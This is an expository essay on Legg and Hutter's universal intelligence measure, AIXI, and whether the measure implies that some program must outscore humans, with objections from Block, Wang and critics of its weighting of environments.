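# Can a Universal Measure of Intelligence Place Machines Above Humans?

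## The claim, and how universal intelligence is defined

Universal intelligence is a mathematical definition of intelligence that applies to people, animals and machines. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed it between 2005 and 2007, when Legg was writing a doctoral thesis under Hutter at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute near Lugano in Switzerland. The definition assigns one number, now often called the Legg–Hutter score, to anything that acts towards a goal. It scores a person by the same rule as a chess program, so machines would rank above people if their scores were higher.

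Legg said as much to a French magazine at the time. In *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, Fievet (2005) quotes him explaining that he and Hutter wanted a more global concept, "of which human intelligence is a specific case". Two decades later, the idea appears in industry planning. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report of June 2026 with Legg and Hutter among its fourteen authors, describes a continuum of machine intelligence. The continuum includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as roughly the level of a median person, and superintelligence, which lies well above that. At the far end is AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer can run exactly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues call their use of the score "not literal", but the score gives the continuum a formal basis, so it matters how Legg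 and Hutter built it.

### Why IQ could not do the job

Psychologists already measure intelligence, but only by comparing people with one another. Alfred Binet's test of 1905 consisted of 30 short everyday tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights, and Binet compared each child's result with those of other children of the same age. William Stern later turned this comparison into a quotient. A ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had a mental age of 12 and an IQ of 12/10 × 100, or 120. Test makers have since abandoned mental age. They now fit raw scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the average of the people on whom the publisher calibrated the test.

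This works as long as the group stays the same. In *Universal Intelligence*, the long paper that sets out the whole theory, Legg and Hutter (2007) point out that some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that the spread of machine performance shifts whenever the technology improves. If a publisher added programs to the calibration group and they outscored everybody, the average person's IQ would fall below 100 although nobody had become worse at anything, and next year's programs would push it down again. Tracking one machine over time, or comparing it with a person, requires a number that depends on that machine alone, which Legg and Hutter call an absolute measure.

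The content of the tests is a separate problem. Remembering digits and doing sums were once considered hallmarks of human intelligence, but both are trivial for a computer. A program made up only of special routines for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. A psychologist can safely assume that no human candidate is like that, but the assumption fails for machines. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a short forerunner of the long paper, considered writing separate tests for different kinds of being, as psychologists do for children and adults. They rejected the idea because the beings they wanted to compare differ in senses, speed, surroundings and much else.

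A machine passes the Turing test, the best-known test for machines, if human judges cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. A machine can improve its chances by faking typing errors and hiding its skill at arithmetic, so the test measures humanness more than intelligence. It also gives only a pass or a fail. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) observes that a continuous score is more informative about small improvements.

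### The informal definition

Legg and Hutter drew on psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. Their 2007 paper quotes ten, from Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience" to Sternberg's "successful intelligence", a person's skill in achieving whatever they want in life. Legg and Hutter find some recurring features in them. Intelligence belongs to an individual who is dealing with something outside itself. It involves success, which presupposes a goal, though the definitions leave open what the goal is. Many of the ten also stress learning and adapting, which implies that the individual cannot fully know its surroundings in advance and has to cope with a range of possibilities. Legg and Hutter combine these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial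 Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005), which first sketched the project, contains an almost identical sentence, with "general ability" in place of "ability".

The psychologists' definitions support Legg and Hutter's somewhat less than a list of ten suggests. Legg and Hutter say they chose these ten because the definitions take a similar perspective. For others that fit less neatly, such as Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking", they argue either that the definition moves the problem of defining intelligence elsewhere or that their own definition already covers it. Their reading of the field is reasonable, and they describe it as mainstream rather than settled. But all ten psychologists were thinking about living creatures, mostly people, and Legg and Hutter themselves extended the idea to arbitrary machines.

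Legg and Hutter deliberately leave reasoning, planning, memory and language out of the sentence. They regard intelligence as the effect of whichever such capacities a system has, possibly including ones that humans lack. They also leave out efficiency. They remark that if a rat could learn and solve problems at the human level, nobody would rate it above a human just for having a smaller brain.

### Agents, environments and rewards

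The mathematical version of the sentence starts with an agent, which is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and then the agent acts again. The 2006 paper gives nearly the simplest possible example. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, there is nothing to observe, and the reward always equals the action. The best strategy is to always choose 1, but the agent has to find that out.

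Legg and Hutter use rewards to solve a practical problem they take from research on animals. A tester can explain a task in words to a person, but not to a dog or an unfamiliar program, so the tester rewards the right behaviour, as a dog trainer does with treats. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns reward can vary without limit. One environment may reward winning a game, and another solving a puzzle. The final formula has no separate symbol for goals because each environment already defines its own.

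Legg and Hutter give a fuller example, the Two Coins Game. In each round, two 50-cent coins are tossed and the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins, worth a dollar together, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads a quarter of the time each, so guessing "one" earns an average of 50 cents a round, against 25 for either alternative. If the coins are biased so that each lands heads more than two thirds of the time, "two" becomes the better guess, and an intelligent player would notice the run of heads and switch.

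An agent's policy, written π, is the rule that determines which action it takes after every possible history. "Always guess one" is a policy. "Guess one for fifty rounds while counting heads, then guess two if more than two thirds of the tosses were heads" is a more intelligent policy. A policy may involve chance, in which case it gives a probability for each action. It doesn't matter what produces the policy. Legg and Hutter allow an algorithm, an incomputable function "or even a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that two agents that always act alike therefore get exactly the same score, even if one needs infinitely more computation to choose its actions.

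The measure must also account for when rewards arrive. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds experimenting, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the first is far ahead, with about 90 against 36. They draw level at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Which is better depends on how much one cares about the future. The usual remedy in this branch of computer science is a discount rate that shrinks later rewards by a fixed percentage per round, but each rate gives a different measure of intelligence. With a 5 per cent discount, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure, so they admit only environments in which the total reward over an endless game can never exceed 1. The preference for early or late reward is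 then part of the environment. An agent's value in an environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect there, which always lies between 0 and 1.

### Which environments, and how to weigh them

"A wide range of environments" should be as wide as possible, but it cannot include everything. Most mathematically possible environments have no finite description, and most would have no structure for an agent to learn from. Legg and Hutter therefore keep only the computable ones. An environment is computable if some program, running on an idealised computer with no limit on time or memory, can calculate the probability of each observation and reward after any given history. Computable environments can still involve chance. A game with fair coins qualifies because a very short program can state that heads has a probability of one half, even though no program can predict the actual tosses.

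The set of environments is still infinite, so a sensible average can't give them all equal weight. Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. They note that intelligence tests already depend on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but then gives 58. The examiner marks 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. Similarly, an agent that favors simple explanations will look intelligent only if simple environments carry most of the weight.

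The formula for universal intelligence measures simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity despite its length, because a short program can print 0 a trillion times. A typical irregular string of the same length has no such shortcut, so its shortest program is about as long as the string itself. An environment's complexity is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes it.

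Program length depends on the programming language, and the reference machine, the universal computer chosen for measuring length, determines that language. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translator program, so changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to every complexity. This limits the effect of changing machines, but Legg and Hutter concede that it can still change which of two agents scores higher.

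An environment with complexity $K$ gets the weight $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment of 10 bits weighs 1/1,024, and one of 11 bits weighs 1/2,048. Mathematicians call this weighting the universal prior.

An environment's complexity is different from its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with an enormously rich set of relationships between actions and observations, in which the reward is always the maximum whatever the agent does. This environment is very complex but as easy as possible. Difficulty in the ordinary sense depends on how complicated the simplest good solution is, which the formula does not include. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor applies to an agent's hypotheses about its environment, and a hypothesis has to model the environment whether or not all the detail matters for reward.

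They also say that success in a single case proves little. In one example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it, until the thirteenth note, when he shoots anyone who answers "Yes". A sensible player will have learned to say "Yes" and is shot, while a dim one who never noticed the pattern may survive by luck. The definition should reward the choice most likely to succeed given what the agent has seen, and it does so by averaging over a great many environments.

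### The formula

With these pieces in place the definition is one line:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Υ (upsilon) stands for universal intelligence, π for the agent's policy, and μ for an environment in the set E of computable environments with bounded reward. In terms of the informal definition, π is the "agent", $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is its "ability to achieve" what μ rewards, and the sum over E is the "wide range". The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ comes from Occam's razor and has no counterpart in the informal definition, so a critic could accept that definition in full and still want a different weighting.

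An example with invented numbers and only three environments shows how the sum behaves. It compares a generalist that performs passably in all three with a specialist that performs perfectly in the most complex one.

| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Generalist's value | Specialist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 5 | 1/32 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

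The generalist scores about 0.094 and the specialist about 0.017. Performing perfectly in C adds less than 0.001 to an agent's score, because C is seven bits more complex than A. The real sum covers infinitely many environments, but the weights add up to at most 1 and each value is at most 1, so every agent scores between 0 and 1. Unlike IQ, the score doesn't depend on how any other agent performs, and Legg and Hutter conclude that it allows direct comparison "on a single scale".

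No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so no one can calculate the exact universal intelligence score of any real system. Legg and Hutter accept this, but distinguish a definition of intelligence from a test of it. They compare the situation to randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. In practice, people test for as many regularities as they can and keep the definition unchanged. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes the same limitation as the measure's major downside, because no one can apply the theoretical definition directly to agents in the real world.

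### A ladder of example agents

Even without exact scores, one can sometimes argue that one agent must score higher than another. Legg and Hutter do this for a series of agents, starting with one that picks all its actions at random. Its score is low, and only an agent trying to do badly would score lower. The score is still above zero because some environments give high reward no matter what the agent does. In all the others, the agent fails to exploit even simple regularities.

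Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores "very low". Its value in the chess environment is very high, but that environment has a small weight. Deep Blue can do nothing except play chess, so the other environments add almost nothing to its score. Legg and Hutter had already told Fievet in 2005 that this result agreed with their view of intelligence as a strong ability to adapt. They said that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player the next day, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. Anyone who finds the low score odd because they consider chess mastery a high form of intelligence disagrees with the informal definition rather than the arithmetic.

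Legg and Hutter place a very simple learner above both the random agent and Deep Blue. This agent keeps a table of its observations, the actions it took in response and the rewards that followed. When an observation recurs, it takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random to look for a better one. It has no skill at chess or anything else, but many environments, simple and complex, contain some regularity that it can learn this way.

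The table-keeper's weakness shows in a simple environment with two actions, up and down, and nothing to observe. The agent gets a reward whenever its action differs from the one before, and the reward halves each round so that the total stays below 1. The best policy is to alternate, but the table-keeper cannot discover this because its table doesn't record what it did last time. It tends to settle on whichever action has the better record and repeat it, which earns nothing. (An agent acting at random would switch half the time, so it probably beats the table-keeper here. The claim that the table-keeper is better covers almost all environments, but not every one.) An agent that keeps statistics for the last two actions, observations and rewards can learn to alternate, so it ranks higher. One can keep lengthening the memory in the same way.

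Memory alone does not help when the best action has no immediate benefit. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. In each round, an agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, it slides down in the next round whatever it does, and earns sixteen times what resting would have earned in that round. Rewards again halve each round. Resting through the first two rounds earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding earns 0.25. An agent that looks only at the next reward stays at the bottom, except when it climbs by accident, while one that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards will climb. Legg and Hutter rank this second agent above the one with the two-step memory.

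These comparisons are informal and hold only "in general". A larger table, for example, takes longer to fill, and a slow start could lower an agent's score in an environment where the early rounds are worth most. The ordering is still plausible for agents this simple. But Legg and Hutter acknowledge that with more complex agents, it is usually hard to establish by theory which of two has the higher score. People and modern AI systems are both far more complex than any agent compared so far.

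### AIXI, the maximum

The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which Hutter defined some years before the measure existed. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it might be, and initially gives each one the weight $2^{-K}$. After every observation it updates the weights by the rules of probability, so hypotheses that predicted badly lose weight. To choose an action, it considers all the ways the future could unfold under the remaining hypotheses and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Genewein and colleagues point out that this leads AIXI to explore without any extra rule. It tries something unfamiliar when the knowledge gained is likely to bring more reward later, and stops exploring once it is certain enough about its surroundings.

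AIXI's score is the maximum in the sense that no agent has a higher average reward over all computable environments with these weights, which is the average Υ measures. AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. In a Two Coins Game with two double-headed coins, for example, an agent that blindly guesses "two" can beat it in the opening rounds.

Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's own equations, so AIXI's place at the top doesn't independently confirm that the scale tracks intelligence. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg describes this as turning the problem around, since if AIXI really is optimally intelligent, its theory can be used to define a measure. Independent evidence has to come from proofs about AIXI that don't involve Υ. Hutter proved that AIXI's behaviour converges to the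 best possible in any environment where a general agent can achieve this, a class that includes many standard problems of prediction, classification and planning. This result is strong, but it concerns the long run. Legg reports that fast convergence is impossible to guarantee in some settings and that whether it can be guaranteed in others is an open question.

No one can build AIXI because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is incomputable. Even if it were computable, searching through all possible futures would be infeasible in practice. But researchers can write programs that approach AIXI from below and improve with more computing time. Genewein and colleagues take these programs as a sign that the scale is continuous all the way up, though they admit that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for modest gains.

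### The paragraph on humans

Humans fall somewhere between the table-keepers and AIXI, and Legg and Hutter discuss them in one short paragraph. They expect that a person would spot and exploit the structure in extremely simple environments, but find it hard to say what would happen in more complex ones. Much of the human brain is quite specialised because it serves to process input from human eyes, ears and skin. The environments in the sum send their signals as bare symbols, which need not resemble anything a person has ever seen or heard. Legg and Hutter ask whether a human's score is perhaps "not that high compared to some machine learning algorithms", and add that it is difficult to know without experimental results.

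## The argument that a machine can score above humans

How a person would score in Legg and Hutter's environments is a matter for experiment. But there is also an argument that some program must outscore people whatever the experiments find. Its parts come from Legg and Hutter's definition and from a theorem that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved eight years later. Written out in full, it has six steps:

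1. Intelligence is what the Legg–Hutter score measures.
2. Every human has a score.
3. That score is below the maximum.
4. Programs can come as close to the maximum as one likes.
5. Therefore some program scores above any human.
6. Scoring higher is being more intelligent in the sense that matters.

Anyone who accepts all six has to accept that a program could be more intelligent than any human.

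Programs can provably approach the maximum score. The claim that no human reaches it assumes only that people sometimes make mistakes. The fifth step then follows by arithmetic. Suppose, for example, that the maximum is 0.90 and the highest-scoring person who has ever lived would get 0.60. Some program comes within 0.10 of the maximum, so it scores at least 0.80 and beats every human. The same reasoning works whenever there is a gap between the maximum and the best human score.

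The other steps are not mathematical. The first is a claim about what intelligence is, which no theorem can prove. The second assumes that a person has a policy in the formal sense, which is far from obvious. The last is a claim about what is worth caring about. A computer scientist could adopt the score as a convenient definition of intelligence and still doubt that a machine with a higher score has surpassed people in any respect they value.

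### Why no person reaches the maximum

AIXI has the maximum score. Another agent can tie with it only by always choosing an action with the highest expected reward, given everything that has happened so far and averaging over all the environments that could have produced that history.

In the game with two actions, 1 always gives a reward and 0 never does. After several hundred rounds, in which 0 has failed every time she tried it, a bored player chooses 0 again. A second policy is identical to hers except that it chooses 1 at this point and then carries on as she would have done. The two policies get the same reward in any environment that would not have led to this point. In the environments that would have, choosing 1 gets more reward on average, at least on any ordinary reference machine, because the simple rule that 1 is always rewarded has far more weight than rules under which 0 is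 suddenly rewarded in this particular round. The second policy therefore scores higher, so her score was not the maximum, even though the improvement may be minute because this exact sequence of events may be very improbable.

By this standard, the player who is shot for saying "Yes" to the thirteenth $10 note has not made a mistake. Answering differently would gain reward in that one odd environment but lose it in simpler environments, which are given more weight.

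Leike and Hutter give a second reason. AIXI is incomputable, and they infer that no computable policy can have the maximum score. So if some program could in principle reproduce a person's behaviour, however slowly, that person scores below the maximum. The argument from mistakes is still useful because it holds even if human minds do something that no program can.

### How close a program can get

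The proof that programs can approach the maximum is short. Leike and Hutter use a slightly different version of the score, which applies one discount schedule to every environment instead of capping the total reward. They also assume that an agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with its reward.

The argument compares AIXI with a program that takes the same actions as AIXI for the first k steps and then repeats one arbitrary action forever. Such a program exists for every k. There are only finitely many histories of up to k steps, so the program can look up AIXI's action after each one in a finite table, however large that table is.

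For the first k steps the program does exactly what AIXI does, so it can expect exactly the same rewards in every environment. After that it may do much worse. In the worst case it earns nothing forever where AIXI would have earned the full reward at every step. But the discount limits the damage, because the steps after k account for only a fraction of the total value. If $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the discount weights from step t onwards, then

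$$\Upsilon(\mathrm{AIXI}) - \Upsilon(\mathrm{table}) \le \frac{\Gamma_{k+1}}{\Gamma_1}.$$

This bound is the same in every environment, so it also holds for the weighted average across environments. The discount weights have a finite sum, so the fraction on the right shrinks towards zero as k grows. For any positive error, a large enough k therefore gives a table that scores within that error of AIXI.

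The conclusion also holds for Legg and Hutter's original formula, with a small change to the proof. Because total reward is capped, AIXI collects nearly all the reward it will ever get in an environment within a finite number of steps. A finite set of environments carries almost all the weight, so the table only needs to be long enough to cover those steps in each of them. The remaining environments have so little combined weight that losses in them barely affect the score.

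The table is enormous, though. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, so that each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before. Suppose also that the agent can receive only four different percepts, such as a light that is on or off combined with a reward of 0 or 1. To come within 0.01 of AIXI, the table must run until $0.99^k$ drops below 0.01, which takes 459 steps. It needs an entry for every sequence of percepts that could precede an action. (The agent's own earlier actions don't multiply the entries, because the table determines them.) That makes one entry for the first step, 4 for the second, 16 for the third, and $4^{458}$ for the last. The total is

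$$\frac{4^{459}-1}{3} \approx 7 \times 10^{275},$$

or about $10^{276}$. The observable universe contains something like $10^{80}$ atoms. Loosening the requirement helps less than one might hope. Even a table that could fall short of AIXI by 0.5, half the length of the whole scale, would have to run for 69 steps and hold about $10^{41}$ entries.

Nobody could fill in the table either, because AIXI is incomputable and there is no general procedure for working out its entries. A correct table exists only in the sense that at least one of the possible ways of filling it in matches AIXI throughout. The theorem guarantees this but gives no way to find or recognise the correct table.

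So the proof shows that such a program exists, not that anyone could build or run it. In 2007 Legg and Hutter considered whether a theorem might cap the scores of computable agents, though they knew of none. They added that if feasible machines had such a cap and humans performed above it, this would prove that humans have some incomputable element, "perhaps consciousness". Leike and Hutter's theorem rules out a cap below AIXI's score for programs in general, but not for programs that fit into the physical world. It therefore leaves open the possibility that people outscore every machine that anyone will ever build, although it gives no reason to think they do.

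The size of the table also does not show that outscoring people is hard. An agent that alternates between two actions for 459 steps, ignoring its four percepts, can be written in one line of code, but a table for it built the same way would have just as many entries. The proof uses a table, without regard to length, because that method works for any policy, including the worst.

The theorem also applies to machines. No program reaches the maximum score, but programs can come arbitrarily close to it, so for every program there is another that scores higher. The theorem doesn't imply that there is a machine at every level between people and AIXI. Leike and Hutter construct a weighting that puts 99.9 per cent of the weight on one environment, where the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. Every policy then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. The weighting is artificial,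 but it shows that the existence of nearly perfect programs doesn't by itself imply that some programs are only slightly better than people.

### The lookup-table objection

One objection to a program that looks up AIXI's moves is that looking up answers isn't thinking. The philosopher Ned Block raised this objection against the Turing test in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, using an example that closely resembles the program in the proof.

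Block imagines a large and well-funded team that writes down every conversation two parties could type in an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The number of such conversations is huge but finite, since people can type only so much in an hour. The machine stores them all. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine always answers sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers. He compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once and makes brilliant moves that are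 not his own, because he passes each grandmaster's moves to the other.

The example extends beyond typing. Block argues that an intelligent creature could have eyes that deliver something like newspaper pictures, which are grids of black and white dots. Such eyes can produce only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time, so a team could in principle list a response to each. A robot using that list could have every behavioural capacity of a person while only looking up its responses.

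Block also considered the objection that his machine is impossible. On a rough estimate, an hour's conversation would require $10^{1500}$ strings of sentences, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, nothing unintelligent could have that capacity, even in an imaginary case. Defenders of the six-step argument cannot consistently dismiss his machine for its size, since their own proof relies on a table too large for a universe like ours to hold.

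Legg and Hutter reply to Block that their approach is "unabashedly functional". An agent with a very high score can, by definition, succeed in a wide range of environments, and they do not care whether it does so with a clever algorithm or an enormous table. They respond the same way to John Searle's Chinese room, another well-known argument that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything. The score already reflects any understanding that measurably affects performance in some environment, and they see no practical reason to worry about understanding that makes no difference anywhere.

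The two sides are partly talking about different things. Block says that by intelligence he means something like the possession of thought or reason, not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Legg and Hutter want to know how well a machine works. Their answer seems good enough for someone concerned with what a machine might do in the world, because a table that outperformed people everywhere would have the same effects as a mind that did. But someone who takes "more intelligent" to mean "better at thinking" has a reason to reject the first step, which identifies intelligence with the score. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, disputes his example differently, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, the example does not count against definitions based on behaviour.

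The conclusion can also be reached without the table. A program can be given a finite list of environments that together carry almost all the weight, along with their weights. It updates those weights after every percept, as AIXI does, and chooses each action by working through all the possible futures up to step k. It scores below AIXI only by the little it loses in the environments left off the list and after step k. This program considers hypotheses, learns and plans, and Block himself expected an intelligent machine to need mechanisms for learning and problem-solving. It is no more feasible than the table, because it replaces an impossible amount of memory with an impossible amount of computation. But it means the conclusion holds even if lookup tables don't count as intelligent.

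### Whether efficiency belongs in the definition

The obvious way to exclude such programs is to require an intelligent agent to be reasonably economical with resources, as some definitions do. Legg and Hutter quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defines intelligence as "the ability to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". The computer scientist Pei Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A program that stores $10^{276}$ table entries or searches a similar number of futures would not count as intelligent under either definition.

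Legg and Hutter consider adding limited resources to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already works under them and the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Their example of the rat with human abilities is part of this argument. They do think efficiency matters to engineers, who should look for algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation. Their score also rewards one kind of efficiency, since an agent that learns from fewer observations starts collecting reward sooner.

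Wang replies in his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*. He concedes that every theory idealises, but he thinks AIXI leaves out a defining feature of intelligence. A real system has finite hardware, cannot fully control what happens in its environment, and doesn't know when a new goal will arrive or how quickly it will have to act. According to Wang, a system with limited resources has fundamentally different properties from one with unlimited resources, and need not become more like it as its resources grow. He also accepts that, on his account, once a computer has an adequate algorithm for a problem and the hardware to run it, solving that problem takes only computation, not intelligence. In his view, this is why people stop describing a problem as AI once someone has solved it.

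The rat example is a weak objection to Wang's definition of intelligence. It shows that people do not divide ability by brain size, but Wang doesn't do that either. His definition concerns whether a system can adapt when its knowledge and resources are insufficient, and a rat with human abilities would presumably do this as well as a human. The example counts against a definition that awards extra intelligence for a smaller brain, but not against one that excludes agents with unlimited resources.

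Block has a stronger objection to efficiency requirements. He considers a proposal, based on a remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that an intelligent system must avert exponential explosion, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the computation it needs. He points out that anyone who adds this condition has conceded his main claim, that intelligence depends partly on how a system works inside. The condition is also hard to set at the right level. If a system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to be useful, some version of his conversation machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human brains may also succeed only by postponing it.

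Experiments cannot settle which definition is better. Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions, which describe how people use a word, from working definitions, which set a goal for research. He would judge a working definition by its similarity to common usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity, but he admits that these can conflict and that researchers weigh them subjectively. The Legg–Hutter score is very exact but weak on common usage, since few people would call a gigantic table intelligent. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a peer-reviewed reply to Wang, suggests moving modestly toward Legg and Hutter's definition by giving success at tasks a slightly larger role. It argues that this would better match how people use the word for animals and human experts.

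Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the fifth step, that some program outscores every human, follows from a theorem if humans have scores at all. If the definition also requires efficiency, the step becomes a claim about what physically possible computers can do, and the evidence for it has to come from engineering.

### What "above" means

An agent can rank above another and still do worse in some environments. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy dominates any other over the full set of computable environments. AIXI therefore doesn't dominate a person, or even a program that repeats the same action forever.

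To see why, suppose that some machine did dominate a particular person. The two must behave differently somewhere, so there is a first point where, given the same history, they would take different actions. We can then build an environment that plays back the percepts of that shared history and checks the next action. It gives the full reward forever if the action is the one she would take, and nothing forever otherwise. She does better than the machine in this environment, so the machine doesn't dominate her. The environment is computable even if she is not, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such constructions "buddy environments". The game with the $10 notes works similarly.

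The machine has buddy environments too. It and humans each have infinitely many, so counting environments can't show which is better. "Above" can only mean a higher average under some set of weights. With weights of $2^{-K}$, a buddy environment usually has very little weight, because its program has to contain the shared history. With four possible percepts, each step of an irregular history takes about two bits to record. Fifty such steps take about 100 bits, so the environment's weight is around $2^{-100}$, or less than $10^{-30}$.

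*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to this bias towards simple environments. It argues that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet performance in those of 100 or below almost completely determines an agent's score. The claim about scores is a little too strong as a general rule. Each environment with a complexity above 100 has a weight below $2^{-100}$, but there are infinitely many of them, and their total weight depends on the reference machine. Still, an agent can rank above a person despite losing in a vast number of environments, including any that the person cares about.

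The last step of the argument is that a higher score means higher intelligence in the sense that matters. Legg and Hutter defend the score as meaningful whether or not one calls it intelligence. They argue that an agent with a high value of Υ performs well in most simple and moderately complex environments, so it would be a powerful and flexible technology with many potential uses. This is persuasive for agents near the maximum, but an agent could score above humans without being near it if the human score is modest, as Legg and Hutter themselves suspect it may be. If people do badly with bare symbols, a fairly ordinary pattern-learning program might outscore them and still be useless in a kitchen or a courtroom. A defender can point to programs close to AIXI, which would be impressive by any standard, but the argument shows only that such programs exist.

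## Which environments count, and how much each one weighs

The choice of environments and their weights determines whether a fairly ordinary program could outscore people and still be useless in a kitchen. Legg and Hutter count only computable environments and give simple ones more weight. Critics have questioned both decisions, but the weights affect a comparison between people and machines far more.

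### Computable environments

If the real world is not computable, the score leaves out the environment people live in. Legg and Hutter's main reply is that no law of standard physics is incomputable in the relevant sense, and no experiment suggests that such a law must exist. Quantum and chaotic systems can be extremely hard to calculate, but a program with enough time could do it. A quantum computer may solve some problems faster than an ordinary computer, but it can't compute anything that an ordinary one never could. Their second reply is that if physicists did discover an incomputable process, it would probably lead to a new model of computation, and someone could rebuild the definition on that. Third, even if nobody rebuilt it, a computable approximation of the universe would still be extremely accurate in a huge range of situations, so an agent that copes with many computable environments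 would most likely cope with the real world.

Genewein and colleagues describe the assumption about physics as widely but not universally accepted, citing Roger Penrose's proposal that understanding consciousness may require new and possibly incomputable physics. They also note that AIXI is itself incomputable, so no computable environment can contain it, and an AIXI agent cannot consider the possibility that it is dealing with another AIXI agent. A recent extension of the theory allows for other universal agents.

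*A Universal Intelligence Measure for Arithmetical Uncomputable Environments* (Oswald, Ferguson and Bringsjord, 2024) extends the measure beyond computable environments, which is an example of the rebuilding that Legg and Hutter had in mind. "Arithmetical" refers to a standard hierarchy of problems that one can state exactly with whole numbers and the phrases "for all" and "there exists". The hierarchy includes many problems that no program can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. An environment that showed the agent programs and rewarded it for correctly saying whether each one ever stops would be arithmetical but uncomputable.

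Including uncomputable environments would change everyone's score, but some program would still outscore every human. The lookup-table proof works whether or not a computable process generates the rewards. In the halting game, the table would contain the right answers to the finitely many questions that could come up in the rounds it covers.

### Why the weights cannot be equal

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in a well-known form in 1997, no method does better than any other on average if all problems count equally. Legg and Hutter mention a critic, Edmonds, who concluded from this that universal intelligence is impossible.

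A small case shows how the theorem works. A player sees the digits 1, 1, 1 and has to guess whether the next is 0 or 1. Only two four-digit sequences begin that way, 1110 and 1111. If they count equally, either guess is right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true after any other three digits, so over all sixteen sequences, a player who looks for patterns does no better on average than one who tosses a coin. In general, for every problem in which a clever choice succeeds, there is another that looks the same up to that point but in which the opposite choice succeeds.

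If 1111 has four times the weight of 1110, however, guessing 1 earns four fifths of the available credit. This is Legg and Hutter's answer to Edmonds: their measure weights environments unequally, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The answer is correct, but it means that the claim about machines also depends on unequal weights. With equal weights, every person and program would have the same score, so no program could rank above people.

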